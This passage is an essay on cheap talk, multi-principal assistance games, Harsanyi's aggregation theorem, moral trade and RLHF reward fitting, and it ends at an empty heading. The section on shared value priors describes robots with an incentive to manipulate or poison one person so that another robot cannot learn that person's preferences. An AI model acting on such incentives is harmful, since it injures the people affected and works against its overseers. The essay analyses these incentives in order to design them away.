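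A robot can also learn a person's preferences correctly and then choose an outcome that is worse for the person. Suppose the office robot values each paperclip at θ + 0.1 and each staple at 0.9 − θ. A person with θ = 0.5 makes one of each, and the robot correctly concludes that θ is about 0.5. By the robot's own values, 90 paperclips are worth 54, while 50 paperclips and 50 staples are worth 50 in total, so it makes the 90 paperclips. These are worth 45 to the person, who would have got 50 from the mix. If the person could announce θ and the robot believed it, the person would do better to announce 0.4. A robot that realised this would stop taking such announcements at face value, so even a small difference in payoffs reduces what the robot can learn.

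### Why biased advisers are vague

If two agents' interests are directly opposed, neither can convey information to the other by talking. Suppose that an accident sometimes makes the Autobahn worth −1 to a driver instead of 6, and that only driver 1 knows when it has. Driver 1 takes the Autobahn when it is clear and the beachfront after an accident, and in either case wants driver 2 to take the other road, which is the wrong one. If driver 2 believed driver 1's reports, driver 1 would lie, and if driver 2 did the opposite of what they suggested, driver 1 would tell the truth. In equilibrium, driver 2 therefore ignores the reports.

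Most advisers have something in common with the people they advise. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked how much such an adviser can convey by "cheap talk", meaning messages that cost nothing to send, commit nobody to anything and can't be checked. Suppose a roofer inspects a roof and finds that its wear is ω, where every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The owner hears the roofer's report and spends an amount a on repairs. The owner wants spending to match the wear, and the roofer wants it to be higher by b:

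owner's payoff = −(a − ω)², roofer's payoff = −(a − ω − b)².

The owner can't rely on exact reports of the wear. If the owner believed them, the roofer would report ω + b. If the owner subtracted b to correct for this, the roofer would report ω + 2b. But the roofer may still truthfully report that the wear is "light", "moderate" or "heavy". To exaggerate, the roofer would have to move up a whole category, which might raise spending by more than the roofer wants.

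We can calculate the categories by a method that Wolitzky (2024) sets out in *Lecture 4* of a course on game theory. An owner who knows only that the wear lies in a certain interval spends the amount at its midpoint. Let t be the border between two intervals, the lower of length L and the upper of length U, so that their midpoints are t − L/2 and t + U/2. A roofer who finds wear of exactly t must be indifferent between the two messages, or roofers just to one side of the border would switch. The roofer's ideal spending, t + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

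t + b = t + (U − L)/4, which means U = L + 4b.

Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. If there are N intervals and the lowest has length ℓ, their lengths add up to Nℓ + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since ℓ has to be positive, an equilibrium with N messages exists only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

For b = 1/20, the left-hand side is 0.6 with three messages and 1.2 with four, so at most three can survive.

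| Message | Wear | Owner's spending |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Moderate | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Heavy | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

The lowest category is the narrowest because a roofer who wants more spending is most believable when recommending very little. When b reaches 1/4, the roofer cannot credibly send even two different messages, so the owner learns nothing.

The vagueness hurts both of them. With three messages, the owner's average squared error is about 0.016, compared with 0.083 if the roofer said nothing and zero if the roofer always told the exact truth. The roofer's average loss is always the owner's plus b², so the roofer loses 0.018 with three messages and would lose only 0.0025 by being exact. A roofer who could make a binding promise to be honest before inspecting the roof would therefore want to make it. (In disputes, the inability to be believed can also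 lead to fights that both sides would rather avoid.)

Crawford and Sobel proved that, for a wide class of preferences, every equilibrium divides the possible states into intervals like this. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the proof, and the theorem still holds. Under further assumptions, the listener does better as the two parties' preferences become more alike, if they settle on the equilibrium with the most messages. They might instead settle on an equilibrium with fewer messages, such as the one in which the owner ignores everything the roofer says.

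The conclusion that a biased adviser can never be exact depends on a continuous range of states. If the wear could only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, a roofer with a bias of up to 1/8 would have no reason to lie, since even the smallest lie would overshoot what the roofer wants. Advisers can also say more when there is more than one thing to talk about. Wolitzky describes a seller of two products who wants the buyer to take either one and doesn't care which. The buyer would never believe that both are excellent, but can believe the seller about which is better. In his example, telling the buyer which is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and leaves the buyer better off.

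### Language models as biased advisers

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had eight language models play the adviser in this game. They gave each model the state, the bias b and the payoff rule, and the model sent one message. They then fitted a statistical procedure to guess the state from the message, and measured the share of the information about the state that got through, from 0 to 1. The averages below leave out one model that often failed to give usable answers.

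| Bias b | Most messages possible in equilibrium | Information conveyed in that equilibrium | Information conveyed by the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models conveyed less information as the bias grew, but always far more than the theory allows. They did this by stating the true value ω plus the bias b. At b = 0.01, 99.5 per cent of the reports were within 0.002 of ω + b. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff rather than to be honest made almost no difference.

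Hasani Balyani and colleagues treat this as unusual truthfulness, but a purely self-interested adviser who expected to be taken at face value would also report ω + b. In *Modeling Strategic Communication*, Crawford (2017) argues that people often reason this way. They imagine a naive listener, work out the best response, and stop after a step or two, before reaching the equilibrium. People in laboratory experiments also tend to reveal more than the theory predicts. The models built for step-by-step reasoning could do better when told how many intervals the equilibrium has, naming a correct interval in 20 to 99 per cent of their messages, depending on the model.

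The inflated reports did no harm in this experiment because the statistical procedure used the true states to estimate how much to subtract. A listener who doesn't know about the bias can't make this correction. Crawford gives the example of a Merrill Lynch analyst during the technology bubble who kept publicly recommending an internet company's shares as the price fell from about $23 to below $5, while disparaging them in private emails. Merrill Lynch had been seeking the company's business. Investors who knew this could discount the advice, but others would have lost money by following it.

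### One robot serving several people

A robot that serves several people can't have exactly the same payoff as each of them, so they are all in the position of the office worker whose robot liked paperclips too much. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, study a robot that watches each person demonstrate what they want and then tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs. (Whether the sum is the right thing to maximise is a separate question.)

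Robots commonly learn from demonstrations by matching their average. Suppose two people share an office, one likes it at 20 degrees and the other at 24, and a robot sets the heating to the average of the temperatures they choose. If both choose the temperature they like, the robot sets it to 22. But if the second person chooses 28, the robot sets it to 24, which is what that person wants. With N people, one person can get the result they want by demonstrating N times that value minus the sum of the others' demonstrations. Fickinger and colleagues show that a computer can quickly find the best misleading demonstration even in more complicated tasks, so the difficulty of the calculation does not prevent this manipulation.

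If both people exaggerate, they push each other to opposite ends of the dial. With a dial that runs from 10 to 30, the first chooses 10 and the second 30, and the office is at 20 degrees. This is exactly what the first person wants, but only because of where the dial stops.

People have less reason to exaggerate when their interests overlap. An earlier paper with the same title, by Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), simulated two people teaching a robot to move around a grid. An honest demonstration was best for the second person when the first valued something the second also valued, but a misleading one was better when the first valued something the second didn't care about.

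A better learning method would not, in general, stop people from gaining by misleading a robot. In 1973 Allan Gibbard proved this limit for procedures that turn people's choices into one of three or more possible outcomes without using chance. If people can have any preferences over the outcomes, such a procedure can guarantee everyone a choice that is best whatever the others do only if a single person decides the outcome. In 1978 he extended the result to procedures that use chance. To give the same guarantee, these must pick at random among rules that each either let one person decide or allow only two outcomes. A robot could, for example, pick one person at random and do what that person demonstrated. Nobody would gain by misleading it, but it would ignore everyone else.

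Fickinger and colleagues apply Gibbard's theorem by treating each demonstration as a vote and the robot's later behaviour as the result of the election. The learning algorithm is then a complicated voting rule, and the theorem covers all voting rules.

Gibbard's theorem still leaves some ways to prevent exaggeration. If three people shared the office, the robot could use the middle one of their three temperatures, and nobody could gain by exaggerating. This works because each person likes the temperature less the further it is from their favourite, whereas the theorem allows for any preferences. Fickinger and colleagues doubt that preferences in real tasks are usually so simple. If payments are possible, the robot could also charge people for the harm their demonstrations cause the others, as with the road tolls.

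### Making demonstrations costly

Fickinger and colleagues' own solution is to learn from actions that people care about for their own sake. Suppose the second office worker has to spend some time alone at the temperature they choose before the robot takes over, and that this time matters as much to them as the time afterwards. Their discomfort grows with the square of the distance from 24 degrees. If the first worker honestly chooses 20, the second does best to choose 24.8 instead of 28.

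More generally, a person maximises β times the reward from their own demonstration plus the reward from what the robot does afterwards. If β is so large that any misleading demonstration loses them more reward than the robot's later behaviour could make up for, everyone demonstrates what they really like, whatever learning method the robot uses. Gibbard's theorem no longer applies, because people now care about their own demonstrations as well as the robot's behaviour.

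A smaller penalty also helps. Fickinger and colleagues consider three people voting on three options, with ties broken at random. Each voter's values for the options add up to 1. Suppose the other two people have voted for your second and third choices. Voting for your favourite causes a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to you on average, while voting for your second choice makes it win. If voting carries no penalty, you do better by voting for your second choice whenever it is worth more than 1/3 to you, which is true for 1/3 of all possible sets of values.

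If you also receive the value of whatever you vote for (β = 1), abandoning your favourite is better only if twice the value of your second choice is more than the value of your favourite plus 1/3. This holds for only 1/9 of the possible sets of values. Someone who values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 would vote dishonestly in the first case, since 0.4 is more than 1/3. When β = 1, they would vote honestly, since honesty gives 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and dishonesty gives 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Both fractions are shares of the possible sets of values, so they don't measure how often real voters would misreport.

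Fickinger and colleagues cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a machine that people could mislead without facing consequences. Tay learned from conversations on Twitter in 2016, and within a day pranksters had taught it to make racist comments. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where sending offensive messages has consequences.

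Costly demonstrations keep people honest by making them act much as they would if there were no robot, but the paperclip example showed that this can be a poor way to teach. Even honest demonstrations may leave out what the robot most needs to know. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The second option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues therefore also design a procedure in which the robot rewards each person only for options they haven't chosen before, so that people go on to reveal their second and third choices.

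### Assuming that people want similar things

Costly demonstrations address people's reasons to mislead a robot, but when each person has their own robot, the robots may also have reasons to interfere with the people. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, an online forum post, describes two people who want different mixtures of two vaccines. Each tells their own robot which vaccine they prefer, and the robots then make the vaccines. One robot could do better for its owner by poisoning the other person so that the other robot never learns that person's preference.

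The post proposes giving robots a "shared value prior", the assumption that everyone's rewards are similar. A robot with this prior can learn something about what its own owner wants from the other person's statement, but not if it has silenced that person. It therefore manipulates someone only if controlling what they do is worth more than seeing what they would have done otherwise. If the assumption were true, designers would have a selfish reason to adopt it, because their robots would learn faster.

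If the assumption is false, the robots learn the wrong preferences. Suppose the two office workers move to separate rooms, each with its own robot. A robot that treated 20 and 24 as two readings of the same preference would set its owner's room to 22, even though each person could now have the temperature they like. A robot that treated the assumption as uncertain would correct this as it observed its owner more. But once it has observed its owner enough, it no longer needs to observe other people, so it also loses its reason not to manipulate them.

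A reader of the post made this objection, calling the proposal a temporary solution at best. The author agreed this was a problem and suggested keeping robots uncertain for longer, for instance by allowing that people's preferences may change. Another reader pointed out that a robot dealing with many people could learn enough from some of them and manipulate the rest.

Correctly assuming that people share an objective may not help if that objective is self-regarding. In the two-road game, a car that sees the other car's passenger ask for the Autobahn can correctly infer that its own passenger would like the Autobahn too. This gives it more reason to keep the other car off that road.

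## Compromise by maximising a weighted sum of utilities

Fickinger and colleagues' robot maximised the sum of several people's payoffs. Agents who disagree could do something similar without a robot if they agreed on one utility function that reflects what all of them want, and each maximised that instead of their own. They would then be a team with no conflicting goals. In 1955 Harsanyi proved that, under conditions that look quite weak, the joint function has to be a weighted sum of the individual ones.

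### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem has three premises. Each individual's preferences over lotteries meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so each individual has a utility function. The group's preferences meet the same conditions. Finally, the group respects unanimity: if everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group, and if someone also strictly prefers it, the group strictly prefers it too. It follows that the group's preferences maximise

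W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

where u₁ to uₙ are the individuals' utilities and the weights w₁ to wₙ are positive. (Harsanyi originally assumed only that the group is indifferent when everyone is, which allows weights of zero or less.)

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs almost no mathematics. Suppose Ann and Bob will each receive a piece of fruit. Both like bananas best and coconuts least, so we can set each person's utility at 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut. On the group's scale, a banana each is worth 1 and a coconut each is worth 0. We want to find the value, on that scale, of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

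Consider two lotteries. In the first, a fair coin decides whether Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry, or both get coconuts. In the second, the coin decides whether Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut, or Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut in both lotteries, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Neither of them prefers one lottery to the other, so the group can't either:

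½ W(apple, strawberry) + ½ × 0 = ½ W(apple, coconut) + ½ W(coconut, strawberry).

The group's utility for the two fruits together is therefore the sum of its utilities for each one given alone.

Now suppose Ann values an apple as much as a 0.6 chance of a banana. If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, he doesn't mind which of these Ann receives, so the group must also be indifferent. W(apple, coconut) is then 0.6 × W(banana, coconut). If Bob values a strawberry as much as a 0.8 chance of a banana, the same reasoning gives

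W(apple, strawberry) = 0.6w + 0.8v,

where w is the group's utility for giving only Ann a banana and v its utility for giving only Bob one. These are the weights. If they are equal, each is 1/2 and the outcome is worth 0.7.

This proof assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur together with any outcome for Bob. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that Harsanyi relied on this assumption without stating it. It fails in the case of the two drivers, since they can't both have the Autobahn to themselves. Other proofs, including one in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), don't need the assumption, but they require some linear algebra.

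### Choosing the weights

The theorem does not determine the weights. Suppose the drivers maximise w times driver 1's payoff plus (1 − w) times driver 2's. This sum is 2 + 4w if only driver 1 takes the Autobahn, 6 − 4w if only driver 2 does, and 3 in the traffic jam. If w is 0.51, driver 1 takes the Autobahn every day, and if w is 0.49, driver 2 does. In either case, the driver on the beachfront gets 2, which is less than the 3 it would get without an agreement. If w is exactly 1/2, the two splits are tied, and the drivers can toss a coin.

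No choice of w makes the traffic jam best, even though neither split is better for both drivers. The coin toss is better for both, and when agents can randomise, any outcome that no weights make best is worse for both than some lottery. Critch and Russell (2017) give a geometric argument in *Servant of Many Masters*. If we plot every pair of expected payoffs that two parties could reach, including by lottery, the points form a convex shape. Each point on its upper-right edge lies on a straight line that has the whole shape on one side, and the line's slope gives a pair of weights for which that point is best. Parties who have the same beliefs and want a Pareto-optimal policy will therefore maximise some weighted sum, even if they don't care whether the group is rational.

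Since utility functions have no natural unit, choosing weights amounts to comparing one person's utility with another's. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, distinguishes two kinds of comparison. Someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert compares differences in utility if they ask which friend would gain most from it, and levels of utility if they ask which friend is worst off to begin with. A sum requires only comparisons of differences, while the philosopher John Rawls's principle of helping the worst off requires only comparisons of levels. Harsanyi thought that we can usually judge ordinary pleasures and misfortunes well enough, though he was less confident about judging the enjoyment of people who claim to love a very esoteric kind of abstract art. He also thought that our mistakes don't make these judgements meaningless.

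Harsanyi argued that even if comparisons of utility between people have no factual basis, a group that meets his premises must act as if it made them, much as a rational gambler must act as if every event had a probability. This is true, but it doesn't tell the group which comparisons to act on. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that impartiality would settle that question. If exchanging two people's levels of well-being never makes an outcome better or worse, everyone's well-being must enter the sum in the same way. Parties to a deal may not be impartial, however. In Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), the weights instead reflect power, roughly each side's chance of winning if they fought.

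### Sen's and Diamond's objections

Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that Harsanyi had not justified utilitarianism, because the numbers in the theorem describe preferences between gambles and may not measure well-being. If utility is the square root of well-being, for example, two people with 5 units of well-being each have a total utility of 4.47, whereas one person with 10 and another with 0 have a total of 3.16. Total well-being is the same in both cases, so a utilitarian should be indifferent, but the sum of utilities is higher for the equal split.

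Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept this, but note that someone with this utility function would also rather have 5 units for certain than an even chance of 10 or 0. The theorem still implies that an impartial group that meets Harsanyi's premises must be exactly as averse to inequality between people as it is good for each person to be averse to risk. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves argues that "well-being" was vague before decision theory, much as the "size" of a box might mean its height or its volume, so Harsanyi was entitled to make it precise by using preferences between gambles. The dispute hardly matters for agents who only want a joint objective, because they want their preferences served, and the utilities describe those preferences whatever else they measure.

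Peter Diamond's 1967 objection does matter to the two drivers. With equal weights, sending driver 1 to the Autobahn for certain has a total utility of 8, and so does tossing a coin to decide who goes. Diamond held that the coin toss is better because it gives both people a fair chance. But a group that agrees with him violates Independence, under which a mixture of two equally good outcomes can't be better than either.

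One reply is that such a group could never stop tossing the coin. Once the coin has landed, the group faces a certain split, which it likes less than another toss. Diamond's defenders can answer that the first toss has already given both drivers their chance. This answer treats losing a fair toss as a different outcome from being passed over without one. With the outcomes described this way, the group can prefer the toss without violating Independence. It can also still respect unanimity, provided that being passed over is worse for that driver and not merely offensive to the group.

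### Serving each other's priorities

The two drivers want the same road, so one can have it only at the other's expense. Agents with different priorities can often do much better. Suppose Carla lives in a city and cares mostly about forests, while Dev lives beside a forest and cares mostly about schools. Each has 10 hours a month to give. An hour spent on a cause near home produces 3 units of good, but an hour on a distant cause produces only 1 because of the travel. If F and S are the units produced for forests and schools, Carla's utility is F + 0.2S and Dev's is S + 0.2F.

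| | Dev works for schools | Dev works for forests |
|---|---|---|
| **Carla works for forests** | 12, 12 | 40, 8 |
| **Carla works for schools** | 8, 40 | 36, 36 |

If both serve their own cause, each gets 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 12. If each serves the other's, they produce 30 units of each good, and each gets 30 + 0.2 × 30 = 36. Neither has to care more about the other's cause than before. If local work produced k units an hour instead of 3, the exchange would gain them nothing at k = 1 and would benefit both at any higher k. Without an agreement, Carla would work for schools only if k were above 5.

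Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, calls such an exchange a moral trade when differences in the parties' moral views make it possible. In his example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animals, and Paul eats meat but gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. Paul agrees to give up meat if Victoria gives 1 per cent of her income to the poor. Both consider their own sacrifice small and think the trade makes the world better.

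Even direct opponents can trade. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one for gun control. They could give the $2,000 to Oxfam instead, and neither campaign would lose ground to the other. The trade can still be worthwhile if they disagree somewhat about the facts. If each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other, each believes they are giving up the equivalent of $500 for their cause. The trade is then worthwhile to each of them if they value a dollar to Oxfam more than a quarter as much as a dollar to their own campaign.

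Tomasik describes how compromise can also produce gains because people usually satisfy their most important concerns first. Suppose one group wants to preserve wild ecosystems, another wants to end the suffering of wild animals, and each has an even chance of taking control. If winning is worth 100 and losing 0, fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. They might instead agree to remove many of the animals that suffer, starting with insects that the first group hardly minds losing. Tomasik supposes, for illustration, that both would value this at about 60. Any two parties with diminishing returns have some compromise they both prefer to an all-or-nothing fight. With increasing returns, there may be no such compromise. An agent whose utility is the square of its share of the resources would prefer an even chance of getting them all, with an expected utility of 1/2, to getting half for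 certain, with a utility of 1/4.

The gains can also grow with the number of people. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* considers goods that many people value a little for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries. Suppose 100 people each have one unit of money. Each unit is worth 1 to its owner if spent selfishly, and 0.05 to each of the 100 people if spent on the poor. Acting alone, each person spends it selfishly and gets 1. If they all give, each gets 100 × 0.05 = 5.

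### Trust, verification and leverage

Carla has a reason to cheat. If Dev works for forests as agreed and Carla secretly works for forests too, she gets 40 instead of 36, and Dev gets 8. Ord uses the term *factual trust* for confidence that the other party is keeping its side of the deal. Receipts, yearly checks and a deposit held by a third party, which a cheater would forfeit, can help. Checking becomes harder with distance. Tomasik imagines a compromise between galaxies, in which a distant galaxy could destroy the inspectors, and suggests that members of every faction should live everywhere so that they can watch one another locally.

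*Counterfactual trust* is harder to establish. Victoria needs to know that Paul would not have given up meat anyway. Receipts cannot prove this, and Paul himself may be unsure. Ord thinks this problem is smallest for short agreements between friends.

These difficulties help explain why moral trade is rare, although it does happen. In the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, thousands of people used websites to offer to swap votes with someone in another state. A supporter of Ralph Nader in a closely fought state could vote for Al Gore, while a Gore supporter in a safe state voted for Nader. In 2012 a site called Repledge planned to cancel out donations to the two main parties and send the money to charity, but it closed before making any trades, apparently because of unresolved legal questions.

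A real team would have no reason to cheat, but people can't adopt a new utility function by signing a contract. They may instead be able to hand the decisions to an agent built to maximise the sum of their utilities.

Maximising a weighted sum moves the dispute to what goes into the sum. Suppose two parties with equal weights rate each possible programme from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (their favourite). Party 1 gives a moderate programme 0.5 and party 2's favourite 0.2. Party 2 gives the moderate programme 0.8, so the moderate programme wins by 1.3 to 1.2. If party 2 had rated it at only 0.6, party 2's favourite would have won by 1.2 to 1.1. Better information about party 2 would expose a false rating, but it would not prevent this result if party 2 had truly become less willing to settle, or had appointed a negotiator with more extreme values than its own.

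A party can also gain by changing what will happen if there is no deal. Ord mentions someone who starts eating meat hoping that a vegetarian will pay them to stop. He doubts that this could make moral trade harmful overall, because people who believed it did would stop making offers. But each offer encourages this behaviour only slightly, so a vegetarian might reasonably make one even if the offers together did harm. Counting only the habits people had before trade became possible would remove the incentive, but this would require establishing what those habits were.

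### When beliefs differ

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose two principals own a machine that divides 10 units of money between them each day, and each gets utility √x from x units. Before each division, the machine receives the result of a coin toss. Principal 1 is convinced that the probability of heads is 3/4, while principal 2 is convinced that it is 1/4.

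With equal weights, the machine gives each principal 5 units, for a utility of 2.24. But it could give principal 1 nine units after heads and one unit after tails, with the rest going to principal 2. Each principal then expects a utility of ¾ × 3 + ¼ × 1 = 2.5. Both prefer this arrangement, but no group with a single probability for heads and fixed weights would choose it. The coin doesn't affect the amount of money or its value to either principal, so the best division for such a group is the same after heads as after tails.

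Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved a general result of this kind in 1979. Suppose a group derives its probabilities only from its members' probabilities, and its utilities only from their utilities. If it also adopts any probability they all share and always respects unanimous preferences, its probabilities must be those of one member. Philippe Mongin showed in 1995 that a group that maximises expected utility and respects unanimity must adopt a single member's preferences when members' beliefs and utilities are both sufficiently diverse. Agents who disagree about the facts therefore can't generally merge into one ordinary expected-utility maximiser without letting one agent determine the group's beliefs or preferences, or overruling a unanimous preference.

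Critch and Russell keep unanimity and give up the fixed weights. They prove that a joint policy is Pareto-optimal, judged by each principal's own beliefs, exactly when there are starting weights w₁ and w₂ such that the machine always maximises

w₁ × P₁(observations) × E₁[u₁] + w₂ × P₂(observations) × E₂[u₂].

Here P₁ is the probability that principal 1 originally assigned to what the machine has since observed, and E₁[u₁] is the utility principal 1 would expect from the decision, given those observations. The second term is defined the same way for principal 2. Each principal's weight therefore grows or shrinks according to how well that principal predicted the observations.

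We can see why by imagining a machine that is unsure which of two worlds it is in. In one, principal 1's beliefs are correct and only principal 1's utility counts. In the other, the same holds for principal 2. If the starting weights are the machine's probabilities for the two worlds, its expected utility is the weighted sum that a Pareto-optimal policy maximises. When it sees heads, it updates by Bayes' rule and considers the first world more likely, which raises the weight on principal 1's utility. If the principals have the same beliefs, they predict every observation equally well, so the weights don't change and the policy maximises Harsanyi's fixed sum.

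In the coin example, equal starting weights become 3 to 1 after heads. The machine then maximises 3√x + √(10 − x), which gives principal 1 9 units. After a second head, the weights are 9 to 1 and principal 1 gets 9.88 units. A tail on the second toss would have restored the even split. If principal 1 is right about the coin, we would expect about 15 heads in 20 tosses, and exactly 15 would make the weights 59,049 to 1.

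### A fair bet or a mistake

Critch and Russell compare this shift to settling a bet. In their example, a robot gives a whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice and Bob are each 90 per cent sure of the colour that favours them, so each expects a utility of 27, compared with 20 from half a cake. Critch and Russell argue that such terms could persuade people to share a machine instead of building rival ones, and have in mind nations racing to develop powerful AI.

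The gains exist only because the beliefs conflict. Whatever colour the cake is, the bet produces a total utility of 30, while sharing it produces 40. In the coin example, the total is 4 with the bet and 4.47 without it. Principal 1 gains from the first day's bet only if the true chance of heads is above 62 per cent, and principal 2 only if it is below 38 per cent. At least one of them must therefore be wrong to accept the bet, and both are wrong if the coin is fair.

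Greaves reports an argument by Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people have the final say about their own tastes, but their beliefs about facts don't deserve the same deference. On this view, a unanimous preference carries less weight when it depends on contradictory beliefs. Two adults who knowingly bet may still be entitled to do so. A government that stakes its citizens' welfare in this way is harder to defend, because the citizens didn't place the bet.

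Before betting, the principals should at least find out why they disagree. If principal 1 has watched a hundred earlier tosses, sharing the results could end the disagreement and remove the reason to bet. Critch and Russell assume that the principals have already done this, and that each knows what the other believes but still isn't persuaded.

Even then, the loser may want to withdraw. After one head, principal 2 expects only ¼ × 0.35 + ¾ × 2.24 = 1.76 from the next day's division, less than the 2.24 from an even split. So principal 2 would like to cancel the arrangement after a single toss, even though it hasn't changed its mind about the coin. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the policy works only if the principals stand by it after the bets are settled. If either can switch the machine off, the other can't count on collecting its winnings, which makes the bet much less attractive even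 before the first toss.

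## Training one reward function on people who disagree

To train a language model, developers pool people's judgements and fit one reward function to all of them, so the fitting method determines how much each person's view counts. Critch and Russell's two principals know that they disagree and settle the terms before they share a machine, but the people whose judgements shape a language model seldom do anything like this.

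### How the fitting works

A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then usually adjust it by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the standard version. Raters see a prompt with two answers and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer y a score r(y) so that

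P(a rater picks y over y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′))).

The Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a rater prefers one to the other. Answers with equal scores are each preferred half the time, an answer that leads by 1 is preferred 73 per cent of the time, and one that leads by 3 is preferred 95 per cent of the time. Developers fit the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. They then train the language model to give answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

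Because r(y) depends on the answer but not on the rater, it assumes that all raters share one utility function. If 70 per cent of raters choose one answer, the formula treats the other 30 per cent as random error around a common judgement. That is reasonable for an arithmetic problem, where the 30 per cent have probably made a mistake, but less so for a question such as how blunt medical advice should be, where they may want something else. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the fitted function as the utility of a "mythical user" who need not resemble any real user.

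### Small majorities and strong preferences

Suppose 51 of 100 raters prefer answer A by 1 unit, 49 prefer answer B by 10, and everyone always picks the answer they prefer. The best-fitting reward function scores A higher than B by ln(51/49), or 0.04. But if everyone got A instead of B, the first group would gain 51 units in total and the second would lose 490.

The last stage of training can magnify even a small lead in reward, such as A's 0.04. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(k·r(y)) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The weaker the penalty for changing the model, the larger k is. If A and B start equally likely and k is 100, the odds of A become (51/49)¹⁰⁰, or about 55 to 1, and the model gives A 98 per cent of the time.

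Real raters are less consistent, which can help. If each rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula with their own utilities, those who prefer A by 1 unit choose it only 73 per cent of the time, while those who prefer B by 10 units almost always choose B. B then gets 63 per cent of the pooled choices. This effect disappears when everyone's preferences are stronger. At 5 and 50 units, both groups are nearly consistent, and A wins again with 50.7 per cent.

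Treating inconsistency as a sign of weak preference also assumes that all raters are equally careful. A hurried rater with strong preferences may produce the same choices as a careful rater with mild ones. This approach in effect uses the amount of noise in raters' choices as the common scale that their utilities lack, and nothing in the comparisons shows whether that scale is right.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a hypothetical example with higher stakes. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. The high-income customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This saves most users a small inconvenience but deprives the others of advice they may need to afford college.

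### The hidden voting rule

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that when raters differ, the fitted reward function ranks answers by their Borda count, which here means the share of raters who prefer an answer to an alternative, averaged over the alternatives. The name comes from an eighteenth-century voting rule. Halpern and colleagues trace the mathematics behind the result to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on ranking the players in a tournament.

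The proof is short. At the best fit, no small change to an answer's score improves the match with the data, which requires that the answer's predicted share of wins equals its actual share. Against the same rivals, a higher score always means a higher predicted share. The order of the scores must therefore be the order of the actual shares. (This assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give every answer any score.)

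Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| **B** | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| **C** | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest reward even though most raters prefer A. Without C, which is nobody's first choice, A would have won. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers. Critics of Borda count object that this rewards blandness.

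The result also depends on how often the same answer appears in different words. If we add three paraphrases of A that raters like exactly as much as the original, A's average becomes 54 per cent and B's falls to 52. Language models produce paraphrases easily, so the reward can depend on which answers we happen to sample. Halpern and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to give less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but this requires a definition of "close".

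Real reward models can fail in ways that Borda count doesn't. They score every answer with the same limited set of parameters, so correcting one comparison may make another wrong. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a simple linear reward model can rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first.

We can apply the rule to the two drivers' ratings of the four outcomes of their game. Each driver ranks having the Autobahn alone first, then the traffic jam, then having the beachfront alone, and meeting on the beachfront last. Each split and the jam then win 4 of their 6 comparisons, so the reward model gives all three the same score, although the drivers' payoffs total 8 in a split and 6 in the jam. Harsanyi's weighted sum would distinguish them, but calculating it requires knowing how much each driver gains or loses, which consistent choices between pairs don't reveal.

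### How much welfare the method can lose

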